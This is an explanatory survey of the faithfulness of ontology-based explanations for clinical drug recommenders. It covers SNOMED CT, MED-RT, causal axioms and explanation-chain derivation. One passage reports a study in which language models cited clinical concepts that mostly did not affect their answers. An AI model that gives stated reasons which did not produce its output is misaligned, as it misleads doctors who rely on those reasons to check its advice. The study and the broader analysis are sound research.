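# Faithfulness of knowledge-based explanations for machine-learned clinical recommendations

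## Clinical recommenders, medical ontologies and the meaning of faithfulness

A clinical recommender is a computer system that ranks or proposes drugs, tests, diagnoses or other actions for a patient. Developers of a learned recommender use earlier patients' records to fit the rule that turns a patient's record into advice, rather than writing the rule themselves. The advice can be accurate but come without a reason that a doctor could check. Some developers therefore add a knowledge-based explanation, which is a reason assembled from a curated store of medical statements called a knowledge base.

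Suppose such a system recommends lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for a woman with diabetes and high blood pressure, and her doctor asks why. One answer is that her record shows lisinopril at her last two visits, and patients in the training data who had taken a drug before usually got it again. Another is that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs that lowers blood pressure and slows kidney damage in many diabetic patients. Both answers can be true, but only the first describes what the model responded to. The second gives medical facts about the drug, which would be true however the drug had been chosen.

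Suppose the woman becomes pregnant. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, but a model that relies on past prescriptions may keep recommending it, and the explanation about ACE inhibitors and blood pressure would stay the same. A doctor who took that explanation as a description of how the model works would get no warning from it.

### What a learned recommender takes in and puts out

*RES-MR* (2026), a drug recommender built on a language model, states the usual task formally. A patient's record is a sequence of visits v₁, v₂, …, v_T. Each visit contains structured data such as diagnoses and procedures, a free-text clinical note, and the set of drugs the doctor prescribed. The system takes the earlier visits and the current visit's structured data and note, and produces the set of drugs for the current visit. Other recommenders also use laboratory values, and some return a ranked list of diagnoses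 or tests.

Systems differ in how much of the record they use. *Learning Collective Medication Effects via Multi-level Abstraction for Medication Recommendation* (2026) separates methods that use a single hospital stay from methods that follow a patient across several visits, and notes other work that adds the molecular structure of the drugs. *Traceable Drug Recommendation over Medical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) points out that systems that rely on history fall short with new patients and new drugs. A less obvious problem is that a model trained on what doctors prescribed, rather than what helped, learns their prescribing habits, both good and bad.

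The codes in a record typically reach the model as a multi-hot vector, according to *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025). This is a long row of zeros with a one for each code the patient has. Consider a small neural network that receives such a vector, x. It multiplies x by a table of learned weights W and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, which gives a few hundred intermediate numbers h. It then multiplies h by another table U to get one score per drug:

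h = σ(Wx), s = Uh

The system recommends the drugs with the highest scores. No weight in either table stands for "high blood pressure calls for lisinopril". The code for high blood pressure shifts many of the intermediate numbers, and each of those shifts the scores of many drugs. Even a full list of the weights would contain nothing a doctor would recognise as a reason. Real recommenders are usually deeper, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls their prediction mechanism extremely hard to decipher.

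Earlier medical software did not have this problem. MYCIN, an early system for medical diagnosis, reached its conclusions by applying rules that people had written, and it could show a trace of those rules as its explanation. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) says that in systems of that era, a trace answered "how" and a justification answered "why". Rules alone proved inadequate as explanations, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts how researchers turned to justifications and warns that these can shade into persuasion. Still, anyone who doubted a justification could compare it with the trace, which is hard to do for a learned network because its trace is a list of multiplications.

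### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

An ontology is a knowledge base expressed in formal classes and relations. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) defines it as a collection of axioms, which are statements in a logical language that constrain what the terms can mean. Its core is a hierarchy of classes. In the paper's university example, every researcher is a person with a PhD, and Bob is a researcher. A similar medical statement, "every ACE inhibitor is an antihypertensive", is an inclusion axiom because it places one class inside another. A causal axiom states that one kind of condition, agent or process causes another.

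The medical vocabularies that come up repeatedly include the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and SNOMED CT. ICD, from the World Health Organization, sorts diagnoses into a hierarchy of codes that hospitals use for statistics and billing. SNOMED CT covers far more clinical language, including procedures, findings and body structures. It includes tables of concepts, descriptions and relationships, along with mappings to ICD, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT January 2026 International Edition* (2026). The National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT International Edition* page lists a new release for every month of 2026 up to November.

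RxNorm covers drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* shows how RxNorm groups the many names for a 250 mg naproxen tablet under one concept with one identifier, then links that concept to broader ones such as "Naproxen Oral Tablet". RxNorm's own links connect concepts that share an ingredient or a dose form. They can show that a tablet contains naproxen, but not that naproxen relieves pain, so an explanation of a prescription needs another source for the claim about pain.

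A knowledge graph stores medical statements as linked nodes. Each link is a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (drug, interacts with, drug), and one or more ontologies typically fix the types of node and relation. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026) surveys medical knowledge graphs. PrimeKG combines 20 sources into more than 129,000 nodes and 4 million links, and SPOKE draws on 41 databases and 11 ontologies. A path from patient to diagnosis to drug reads naturally as a reason, and some recommenders in the survey show such paths to their users. But PrimeKG has about 31 links for every node, and in a graph that dense, a program can probably find a path between many diseases and many drugs. The existence of a path is therefore weak evidence about why a model chose a particular drug.

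### Faithfulness, plausibility and medical justification

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people, which in medicine means people who know the field. Clinical papers such as *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) have since adopted both definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and a critic can nearly always find an input where the two differ. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and range of inputs.

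Medical justification means reasons for thinking a recommendation is right, whatever produced it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) similarly says that a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. According to *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), good reasons and actual reasons very often diverge in explainable AI. The paper also considers the objection that people do this too. Doctors, for example, often justify a decision without giving their actual reasons, or without knowing them. The paper argues that this human habit is no reason to accept the same from software, and that developers should hold explanations to a higher standard.

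Faithfulness relates an explanation to a model, plausibility relates it to a reader, and medical justification relates a recommendation to the medical facts. Any of them can therefore turn up alone:

- **Faithfulness alone.** *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), which uses the word "fidelity" for faithfulness, imagines a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of an image; an explanation that highlights the background is accurate, and it would neither convince a radiologist nor support the diagnosis.
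- **Plausibility alone.** "Flecainide after a heart attack, because it suppresses extra heartbeats" would have convinced many cardiologists in the 1980s, before a trial found that more patients died on the drug, and a model could have proposed it merely because of the patient's age.
- **Medical justification alone.** "A beta blocker for heart failure, because it shields the heart from stress hormones" would have struck most doctors of the same period as wrong, though trials later bore it out, and again the model could have responded to something else.

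A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output. It may or may not be faithful to the model. *Enhancing chronic disease management*, for instance, treats a diagnosis recommender as a black box, alters its inputs 5,000 times for each case, and fits a simple linear model to the changes in its predictions. That explanation is at least based on the recommender's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a weaker kind, in which developers train a text generator on example explanations. The generator learns to produce convincing text, with no guarantee that the text matches the model.

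Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, measured how often language models' stated reasons affect their answers. They gave 150 medical-exam questions to six models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, and had each model cite the clinical concepts behind its answer. Then they deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model cited both the facial features and the heart defect, and a doctor could accept either as relevant. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the facial features did not.

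An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored a concept, since the remaining clues may support the same answer. The study also found that correct answers depended less on their cited concepts than incorrect ones did (21.2% against 39.8%). Part of that gap may come from unstable answers, which are likely to change after almost any edit. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating a correct answer as evidence that the stated reasons produced it.

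The literature on ontologies sometimes blurs these properties. *NEURON* (2026) states that methods with clinical ontologies can create "more causal and faithful explanations" that agree better with established clinical knowledge. Such agreement bears on medical justification and usually helps plausibility, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model should conflict with established knowledge. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the related point that evaluators cannot treat faithfulness as part of correctness or completeness, because a model can score well on both even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer.

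### Four places for the knowledge base

What a knowledge-based explanation can reveal about a model depends largely on where the developers put the knowledge base.

Designers can keep the ontology **separate from the model**. A program takes the patient's diagnosis and the recommended drug, searches the ontology for statements that connect them, and displays what it finds without examining the model. For lisinopril, it would produce the same account of ACE inhibitors whatever inputs had led the model to recommend the drug. A new release of the ontology could change that account even if the model stayed the same. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) mentions this use, in which knowledge graphs serve solely as a data store to populate explanations. This design can supply a medical justification, but the justification would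 describe the model only by chance.

Developers can use the ontology to **word an explanation fitted to the model's outputs**. For example, they might train a surrogate model, such as a decision tree, to copy those outputs, then describe it in the ontology's terms, so that "lisinopril at the last visit" might become "earlier treatment with an ACE inhibitor". The explanation can be no more faithful than the surrogate, and the new wording can make it less faithful, because the original model may have responded to lisinopril and to no other drug in the class.

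They can **feed it to the model as input**, for example by adding each drug's classes to the patient's codes, or by turning the nodes of a graph into lists of numbers for the network. The medical knowledge can then affect the recommendation, but it may not have done so for a given patient. The survey by Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues includes KGML-xDTD, a system that looks for new uses for old drugs. One component predicts from graph-derived numbers whether a drug treats a disease, and a different component searches the graph for a path to present as the explanation, so the path may not reflect how the prediction was made. Other systems in the survey display attention weights, the numbers a network computes to set how much each input contributes to a weighted sum.

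Or they can make the knowledge base **the route of computation**, as MYCIN's builders did. The system then reaches lisinopril by following statements about the patient's condition and the drug, and it can no longer reach that recommendation if someone deletes a necessary statement. An explanation has the strongest case for being faithful under this design, but only for the steps that run through the knowledge base. If a neural network first extracts the facts from a clinical note, or picks one path out of hundreds, that step needs its own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify like any other.

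Surveys divide the field differently, so they give only a rough idea of how common each design is. *Knowledge-graph-based explainable AI* (Rajabi and Etminani, 2022) reviewed 40 papers from 2018 to 2021, of which 43% were on healthcare, the largest area. Twenty-four used the graph before the modelling stage, nine within the model and eight after it, with one paper in two groups. The "before" group mostly built graphs or extracted features from them, which is closest to using the knowledge base as input. The "after" group does not distinguish explanations produced independently of the model from those fitted to its outputs. The review excluded recommender systems, so its proportions may not apply to them.

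The systematic review *Computational approaches for drug–drug interaction prediction* also found many studies that predict interactions from paths through a graph and often present those paths as explanations. Clinical language models that use a knowledge base while producing an answer are newer. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature back to 2022 and found 21 eligible studies, all from 2025 or 2026. In some, the knowledge base only supplied context to the language model; in others, it could reject an answer and force another attempt. Twelve studies reported an explicit way to audit the output.

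## What causal and inclusion axioms state and leave out

A knowledge-based explanation can be no more informative than its axioms, whichever of these designs produced it. Ontology editors usually write axioms in a description logic, a formal language for describing classes, such as Cataract, and relations between their members, such as "due to". An inclusion axiom, C ⊑ D, means that every C is a D. With an existential restriction, C ⊑ ∃r.D means that every C stands in the relation r to at least one D.

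### What a reasoner derives

A reasoner is a program that works out what follows from a set of axioms. SNOMED CT has a concept for cataract due to diabetes, and three axioms about it might read:

DiabeticCataract ⊑ Cataract

DiabeticCataract ⊑ ∃dueTo.Diabetes

Diabetes ⊑ MetabolicDisorder

Every diabetic cataract is therefore a cataract, and it is due to some case of diabetes. That case of diabetes is also a metabolic disorder, so the reasoner can add a conclusion that nobody entered (⊓ means "and"):

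DiabeticCataract ⊑ Cataract ⊓ ∃dueTo.MetabolicDisorder

A reasoner cannot conclude from the causal axiom that diabetes gives people cataracts. The axiom states that every diabetic cataract is due to diabetes, which would be true even if no diabetic had ever developed one. The reasoner therefore cannot infer anything about the eyes of the diabetic woman on lisinopril.

Facts about individuals go in separate axioms. If a doctor records the clouding in a diabetic patient's left eye under the code for diabetic cataract, the reasoner derives that the clouding is due to a metabolic disorder. But the doctor had already decided the cause by choosing that code, so an explanation that later cites the patient's diabetes only repeats the doctor's decision.

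Many biomedical ontologies use EL, a small description logic. As Confalonieri and Guizzardi note, EL allows only "and" and existential restrictions, which keeps reasoning fast on large ontologies. It therefore cannot express "or", "not" or "in 30% of cases".

### Causes in SNOMED CT and indications in MED-RT

SNOMED CT has two main causal relations, and editors choose between them based on the type of cause. According to SNOMED International's *Disorder Combination Modeling*, "due to" is for causes that are disorders, findings, events or procedures, as in intestinal obstruction due to tuberculosis. "Causative agent" is for organisms, substances, physical objects and forces, as in an ear infection caused by *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.

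SNOMED International's *Clinical Finding Defining Attributes* restricts both relations to direct causes. The mosquito that transmits malaria does not count as its causative agent. If one disorder only predisposes a patient to another, editors use "associated with", which neither asserts nor rules out a causal link. "After" also leaves causation open and records only a sequence.

The restriction to direct causes has exceptions. Under the guidance on combined disorders, editors record inflammation of the pancreas as caused by alcohol, the direct cause, but a type of anaemia as due to alcoholism, which is treated as an indirect cause. A program that always words "due to" as "directly caused by" would wrongly present alcoholism as a direct cause of the anaemia. SNOMED International's *Complication and Sequela Modeling* also lists "due to" and "causative agent" as kinds of "associated with", so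 a program that searches for any "associated with" link will return both causes and loose associations.

A drug's indications, the conditions it is used for, can come from a terminology such as MED-RT. The U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs' *Medication Reference Terminology (MED-RT) Documentation* (2018) lists 18 relations, not counting inverses. Three of them, "may_treat", "may_prevent" and "may_diagnose", link a drug's ingredient to a disease. "CI_with" records a contraindication, "induces" records an effect or state the ingredient causes, and "has_MoA" records the ingredient's mechanism of action. For example, "may_treat" would link lisinopril to high blood pressure, and "CI_with" would link it to pregnancy. Every link carries the name of the authority that asserted it, because links from different authorities can contradict each other.

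MED-RT has only 3,695 concepts, including 811 established drug classes, 781 mechanisms of action and 1,873 effects on the body (U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs, *MEDRT Release Notes 2026.07.06*, 2026). By comparison, the National Library of Medicine (2026) has mapped more than 142,000 SNOMED CT concepts to the American version of ICD.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a class if every member meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is a member. Albuterol, an asthma drug, belongs to a class whose members activate beta-2 receptors in the airways:

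Beta2Agonist ⊑ ∃has_MoA.Beta2Activation

This axiom states only a necessary condition, so a reasoner can derive albuterol's mechanism from its class but not its class from its mechanism. To allow both inferences, editors need an equivalence axiom (≡).

In NDF-RT, the predecessor of MED-RT, the drug classes had only necessary conditions, so a reasoner could not place drugs in them, even when a drug and a class had the same listed properties. In *Using description logics to evaluate the consistency of drug-class membership relations* (2015), Winnenburg, Mortensen and Bodenreider turned each class's conditions into an equivalence. They also matched up relations that had one name for drugs and another for classes, then ran a reasoner over the November 2014 release. As a reference, they used the classes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had assigned to the same drugs.

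The reasoner classified albuterol correctly, but it failed to do so for many other drugs. Of 1,308 drugs with a class from either source, 660 (50%) had identical classes in both, and another 127 (10%) had classes that differed only in specificity. The reasoner found no class for 297 drugs (23%), including losartan, a blood-pressure drug that doctors often prescribe in place of an ACE inhibitor. Of the FDA's 1,396 drug–class links, 571 (41%) did not follow from the axioms.

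Most of the missing links arose because a drug's entry contained too little information or a class's definition required too much. The FDA's file listed no properties for the antipsychotic lurasidone. The definition of the antibiotic ofloxacin's class required that a drug both may treat and may prevent infectious disease, but ofloxacin's entry mentioned only treatment.

The reasoner also derived 300 links that the FDA had not assigned. Some were correct. For example, the antidepressant bupropion blocks the reuptake of norepinephrine, but the FDA's list had omitted that class. Others look doubtful. When the researchers added indications to the drug descriptions, the reasoner classified another antidepressant, citalopram, as a "mood stabilizer", which psychiatrists don't normally do.

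The 41% refers to missing derivations, not false statements about drugs. An explanation program could still copy "losartan is an angiotensin receptor blocker" from the FDA's link. But if the doctor asked why losartan is in that class, the program would have no chain of axioms to show.

### What "causes" means

Causal axioms also seldom come with a clear definition of "causes". *The Representation of Causality and Causation with Ontologies* (Sawesi, Rashrash and Dammann, 2022) searched five literature databases and three ontology repositories for work published between 1970 and December 2020. The search found 8,501 records, or 4,304 after removing duplicates, and the review kept 50 papers that represent the causes of disease in an ontology. Only 14 specified what type of thing a cause or an effect is, and only seven had clear, non-circular definitions. One defined a cause as "the reason why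 some event happens". Another classified "etiology", the cause of a disease, as a kind of lipoprotein, a particle that carries fat in the blood.

The reviewers extracted 131 causal verbs and sorted the papers by the meaning given to the causal link. Some papers fit more than one row.

| Meaning of "A causes B" | Papers (of 50) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| If A, then B | 30 | Radiation causes cancer |
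| A brings out a disposition to B | 7 | A patient is disposed to react badly to a drug |
| A is associated with B | 6 | A genetic factor occurs with a disease |
| A comes before B | 5 | An exposure precedes an outcome |
| A produces B | 3 | One process triggers another |
| A leads to B through a chain of events | 2 | Each step in a disease causes the next |
| A influences B | 2 | Nicotine withdrawal promotes relapse |

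The figure of 30 partly reflects the reviewers' own interpretation. They counted "herbs treat disease" as an if-then claim, and its authors can hardly have meant that herbs always work. But a reasoner has only the formula to go on. In the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which 44 of the 50 papers used, there are three obvious ways to write that radiation causes breast cancer:

- Radiation ⊑ ∃causes.BreastCancer means that every exposure to radiation causes a breast cancer.
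- BreastCancer ⊑ ∃causedBy.Radiation means that radiation caused every breast cancer.
- Radiation ⊑ ∀causes.BreastCancer means that radiation causes nothing except breast cancer.

All three are false. Sawesi and colleagues warn that decision-support software built on such an axiom might exclude breast cancer in a patient with no history of radiation. They also mistakenly gloss "A causes some B" as "A causes B in some cases". In OWL, "some" applies to the cancers, so the axiom still means that every exposure causes at least one.

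Several ontologies use "may cause" instead. This wording suits human readers, but a reasoner treats "may_cause" as just another relation name, with no logical connection to possibility or chance.

Researchers disagree about what a causal link between kinds of disease should assert. *Causality and the ontology of disease* treats a disease as chains of causally linked processes and holds that the effect always follows under certain conditions if no clinician intervenes. It rejects definitions of disease by strict necessary and sufficient conditions, because a contributing factor may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

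In Toyoshima's *Representing Causation* (2019), a cause is whatever triggers a disposition, such as the fragility that a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. Some dispositions always take effect when triggered, and others only with some probability. Toyoshima separates claims about types, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about one person, such as "Mary's smoking caused her to get lung cancer", and mainly analyses the second kind. He also leaves open whether a cause of a cause is itself a cause. A program that joins two causal links into one reason relies on the answer being yes.

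Reading "causes" as "typically causes" may be closest to ordinary speech, but it fails for smoking, since most smokers never get lung cancer. "Always causes" fails for the same reason, unless the outcome depends almost entirely on conditions the axiom doesn't name. The dispositional account handles this case best, but it leaves out how often the effect occurs, so a drug that causes a rash in one patient in ten would get the same axiom as a drug that does so in one in 10,000.

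### What the axioms usually omit

Axioms about treatment also leave out detail. "May_treat" has no field for how well or how often a drug works, so it applies equally to lisinopril and dozens of other blood-pressure drugs. An explanation built from it can support giving the woman one of these drugs, but not choosing lisinopril over the others. SNOMED CT seldom includes severity in its definitions, partly because what counts as severe depends on the disease. SNOMED International points out that a severe cold may be less dangerous than mild pneumonia.

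The axioms leave out dose because MED-RT attaches indications to ingredients, not to tablets of a given strength. Aspirin prevents heart attacks at a low daily dose and relieves headaches at a dose several times higher. If a recommender proposed the low-dose tablet for a headache, the axioms would still supply a plausible-sounding reason.

SNOMED CT's axioms record timing only roughly. The "after" relation covers a disorder that starts during a viral infection and outlasts it, one that starts as the infection clears, and one that starts at a variable time afterwards, so a doctor cannot use it to judge whether a gap of two years is too long. There is also no fixed rule for whether the cause is still present. SNOMED International has editors classify shock due to anaphylaxis as both shock and anaphylaxis, but anaemia due to blood loss only as anaemia, because the bleeding may have stopped.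 The axiom therefore leaves open whether the patient is still bleeding, which matters a great deal to her treatment.

Exceptions are hard to express in a description logic because a new axiom can add conclusions but never cancel one. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Clinical Decision Support Guide* gives the example of propranolol, which lowers blood pressure but can trigger a dangerous attack in a patient with asthma. The statement "Propranolol may treat high blood pressure" still applies to that patient, so the program must also look up a separate contraindication to produce the warning.

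Software may have to infer a contraindication from other entries in a patient's record. First Databank, which sells drug-safety software, links the SNOMED CT code for draining amniotic fluid under ultrasound to its own concept of pregnancy. Without that link, the software could miss a pregnancy recorded only through the procedure.

Finally, general axioms cannot establish what caused a particular patient's illness. Diabetes and high blood pressure can each damage the kidneys. The woman on lisinopril has both conditions, so if her kidneys began to fail, the axioms would support either one as the cause.

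These omissions also limit faithfulness. Suppose the recommender had scored lisinopril highly because of the woman's potassium level, her last dose and the three months since her previous visit. An explanation restricted to classes, causes and indications could not include any of these reasons, even if its developers had full access to the model.

### Missing, wrong and outdated entries

Winnenburg and colleagues measured a 41% rate of missing derivations, but that was more than a decade ago, in a terminology that MED-RT has since replaced. MED-RT's release notes count concepts rather than links, so they give no rate for missing or wrong indications. They do show that the list of drug classes was incomplete, because it grew from 733 in November 2024 to 811 in July 2026, with 27 added in April 2026. Some of the additions probably cover new kinds of drug, and others fill old gaps.

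The notes also show how far MED-RT can lag behind its sources. Every release from April to November 2024 used FDA data from 11 March, so by November the data were almost eight months old. The July 2026 release used data from 11 May, a delay of eight weeks.

*SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (SNOMED International, 2026) reports that the release added 84 concepts to the map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, updated 58 and retired 54. Editors also reviewed more than 100 concepts with ethanol as their causative agent, but the changes listed are to names, not causal links. These counts cannot serve as an error rate because they mix corrections with routine maintenance.

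Causal links in SNOMED CT can be wrong. One concept describes an induced abortion "complicated by" acute necrosis of the liver. The editors have since judged that the liver damage probably came before the procedure, and they plan to retire the concept. Until they do, a program could cite the abortion as the cause of the liver damage.

Conventions also change. *Formal Representation of Disorder Associations in SNOMED CT* (2015) used "hay fever with asthma" as its model example of two disorders that occur together without a causal link, but the January 2026 guidance lists that phrase among examples editors should not repeat.

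A reasoner catches few of these faults because it detects contradictions, and a false causal link usually contradicts nothing. In one ontology that Sawesi and colleagues reviewed, "allergen" was a subclass of "allergy", so peanut protein would count as an allergy. A consistency check will accept this unless another axiom makes the two classes disjoint. Missing axioms are no easier to detect, because OWL treats anything unstated as unknown rather than false.

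Even when the entries are correct, a rule can miss a patient if the software and the patient's record use different editions of SNOMED CT. SNOMED International describes a rule that looks for any kind of asthma using the January 2017 International Edition. The rule would miss a patient whose doctor chose "persistent asthma", a code that existed only in the US Edition. If the rule were meant to stop patients with asthma from being given propranolol, the program could still recommend the drug and correctly explain that it lowers blood pressure.

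## Building an explanation from axioms

A program can turn such axioms into an explanation in five steps, without access to the recommender. It maps the patient's codes and the recommended drug to concepts in the knowledge base, searches for chains of axioms that join them, and drops any axiom a chain does not need. If more than one chain is left, it ranks them. It then puts the top-ranked chain into words.

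Take a man with diabetic nephropathy, which is kidney damage due to diabetes, and a recommender that proposes lisinopril for him. Suppose the knowledge base contains these five axioms, simplified for illustration:

1. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor.
2. Taking an ACE inhibitor causes lower pressure in the kidneys' filters.
3. Lower pressure in the kidneys' filters causes chronic kidney disease to progress more slowly.
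4. Diabetic nephropathy is a chronic kidney disease.
5. Every ACE inhibitor is an antihypertensive.

### Mapping codes to concepts

The man's record lists E11.21, the American ICD code for type 2 diabetes with diabetic nephropathy, and the recommender suggests a 10 mg lisinopril tablet. A map between vocabularies links the ICD code to a SNOMED CT concept, and RxNorm links the tablet to its ingredient. Details can be lost before the program builds its explanation. For example, if his doctor had chosen the code for unspecified chronic kidney disease, the program would have no record of the diabetic cause and would explain lisinopril as a treatment for chronic kidney disease in general.

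The program also has to choose which diagnosis to use in the explanation. The man may have a dozen codes in his record, and without access to the recommender, the program cannot determine which of them raised lisinopril's score. The simplest solution is to try every diagnosis and keep those that a chain connects to the drug. But if a code for gout had been the main reason for the score, the explanation would still omit it, because none of the axioms connects gout to lisinopril.

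### Inferring what explains what

A search needs rules about which axioms it may join. *Ontology-based inference for causal explanation* (Besnard, Cordier and Moinard, 2008) gives such rules. The rules take causal statements, is-a links (inclusion axioms) and background facts as premises. Their conclusions have the form "A explains B because Φ is possible", where Φ is a list of conditions that the background facts must not rule out.

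| Pattern | Premises | Conclusion | Must be possible together | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | A causes B | A explains B | A | Flu explains a fever |
| Upward | A causes B; B is a C | A explains C | A | An alarm causes the sound of a bell, so it explains a noise |
| Downward | A causes B; C is a B | A explains C | A and C | Flu causes fever, so it explains a temperature of 39°C |
| Chaining | A explains B; B explains C | A explains C | All the conditions of both | An alarm explains a noise, and a noise explains a disturbance |

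One rule covers the first three patterns. If A causes B, and some D is both a B and a C, then A explains C as long as A and D are possible together. Setting D equal to B gives the upward pattern, setting D equal to C gives the downward one, and setting B, C and D equal gives the base case.

For the man with nephropathy, the derivation has four steps:

Takes(ACE inhibitor) explains LowerFilterPressure

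LowerFilterPressure explains Slowed(diabetic nephropathy)

Takes(ACE inhibitor) explains Slowed(diabetic nephropathy)

Takes(lisinopril) explains Slowed(diabetic nephropathy)

The first line is the base case. The second uses the downward pattern, since the causal axiom is about chronic kidney disease and diabetic nephropathy is a type of that disease. Chaining gives the third line.

The fourth line replaces a class of drugs with one of its members, which the 2008 rules do not allow. They require an explanation to start from something that appears as a cause in a causal statement, and lisinopril appears only in an is-a link. Besnard and colleagues call the missing rule an easy addition, and *Arguments using ontological and causal knowledge* (Besnard, Cordier and Moinard, 2014) includes it. The 2014 rules also require every explanation to use at least one causal link, so "Lisinopril, because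 it is an ACE inhibitor, and ACE inhibitors are antihypertensives" would not count as an explanation, although clinical software could easily display it as one.

The is-a premises are needed because causal knowledge usually comes at a different level of detail from the patient's record. Pharmacologists state the effect for ACE inhibitors and chronic kidney disease, while the record contains lisinopril and diabetic nephropathy. Writing a causal axiom for every drug and every disease would avoid the problem, but it would create thousands of near-duplicates.

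An is-a link is narrower than ordinary implication because it holds only between a thing and a more general description of it. Ordinary implication cannot replace it in an explanation. In one of the 2008 examples, rain makes a person growl, and anyone who growls must be alive. If explanations could follow any implication, rain would explain why the person is alive. Similarly, lower pressure in the kidneys' filters implies that the man has kidneys, but lisinopril does not explain why he has them.

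The direction of the links matters too. Besnard and colleagues describe a machine whose flywheel, when it slides, causes a sudden step in a vibration signal. A sliding flywheel explains a sharp step, which is a kind of step, but not a slow increase, even though steps and slow increases are both kinds of change in the signal. If a program could follow links up to a general category and then down to a different member, it could go from slower kidney disease up to "slower disease" and down to slower diabetic eye disease, and credit lisinopril with that as well.

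The downward pattern is still permissive. It would apply the same explanation of lisinopril to any other chronic kidney disease, even one in which nobody had tested the drug, unless a background fact ruled it out. The combined rule can be even more permissive. In a 2014 example about weather, very low pressure leads forecasters to expect strong wind, and a hurricane is both a strong wind and a natural disaster. Low pressure therefore explains the expectation of a natural disaster, unless a hurricane is impossible. This is more a guess than a reason, because most strong winds are not hurricanes.

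The 2008 rules also require that a cause always produce its effect, so they exclude "smoking causes cancer". A strict reading would also exclude much of medicine, including the two causal axioms about ACE inhibitors, which do not slow kidney disease in some patients. The rules leave timing to future work.

Even a perfect derivation only relates lisinopril to its effect in the body. None of the axioms are about whether the recommender favoured the drug because of that effect.

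### Trimming the chain and choosing between rivals

A search may collect more axioms than the conclusion requires. The program can trim them by deleting one at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The conclusion still follows without "every ACE inhibitor is an antihypertensive", so the program removes that axiom. It doesn't follow without any one of the other four, so those four form a minimal set.

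There can be several minimal sets. Suppose the knowledge base also states that taking an antihypertensive lowers blood pressure, and that lower blood pressure slows the progression of chronic kidney disease. These axioms create a second route from lisinopril to the man's diagnosis, through blood pressure instead of filter pressure. A single round of deletions finds only one of the two sets, and the order of deletion determines which.

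The program could select the shorter chain, which here is the one about pressure in the kidneys' filters. It could also select the more specific chain, which is the same one, because the blood-pressure chain would fit amlodipine or any other antihypertensive equally well. Both criteria make medical sense, but they depend only on the knowledge base. If the recommender had responded to a high blood-pressure reading, the program would still show the doctor the filter-pressure chain.

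Competing chains of explanation are common even in small examples. Besnard and colleagues give a small abstract diagram of causal and is-a links in which four different paths connect one cause to one effect, none with unnecessary conditions. Their program finds all four in under a second and leaves the user to choose among them.

The 2014 paper treats rival explanations as arguments and counter-arguments. Its case study is Xynthia, a storm that killed 26 people in one group of houses in a French village in 2010. Strong wind, very low pressure and a high spring tide explain the flooding. One objection is that strong wind should have turned on the wind gauge's red light, but the light stayed off. The reply is that the wind was a hurricane, and hurricanes disable the gauge. The method sets out the dispute without settling it, and Besnard and colleagues leave open how to compare competing explanations.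 A doctor could similarly object to the lisinopril chain, for example by pointing out that the man's kidney function kept falling during two earlier years on an ACE inhibitor.

### No chain, or a chain for the wrong drug

If an editor had forgotten to enter lisinopril as an ACE inhibitor, the program would find no chain. It would also find none if the code had mapped to the wrong concept, or if the recommender had proposed a drug with no medical connection to the patient. The program cannot distinguish these cases, because a missing axiom does not make a statement false. Axioms are especially likely to be missing for newer treatments. Trials have shown that dapagliflozin, originally a diabetes drug, slows kidney disease, but a knowledge base that predates those trials would contain no reason to prescribe it for that purpose.

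When a recommendation has no chain, developers can show it without a reason, fall back on a looser link such as "associated with", or hide it. Hiding it would let the knowledge base affect which drugs the doctor sees, but not how the recommender scored them.

A chain of axioms is more dangerous when it supports a bad recommendation. Suppose ramipril, another ACE inhibitor, once made the man's tongue and throat swell. This reaction, angioedema, can block the airway, and doctors avoid the whole class of drugs in anyone who has had it. All four axioms are still true, so the program would produce the same explanation for lisinopril.

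The "because possible" condition does not prevent this. The condition fails only if the background facts show that the man cannot take an ACE inhibitor, and he can take one, although he shouldn't. Developers could block the explanation by entering "patients with a history of angioedema never take ACE inhibitors" as a fact, but this would be false, since some patients take them by mistake. A separate check for contraindications is safer, but it would not show whether the recommender had taken the angioedema into account.

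### Wording, and the older argument about faithfulness

In the early 1980s, programmers of expert systems, which reason with rules written by people, worked on how to word causal chains. MYCIN could cite its rule for treating a serious *Pseudomonas* infection with two antibiotics together, but it couldn't explain that the two drugs reinforce each other, because the rule didn't include that fact. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, describes a prototype with causal rules that could fill such gaps.

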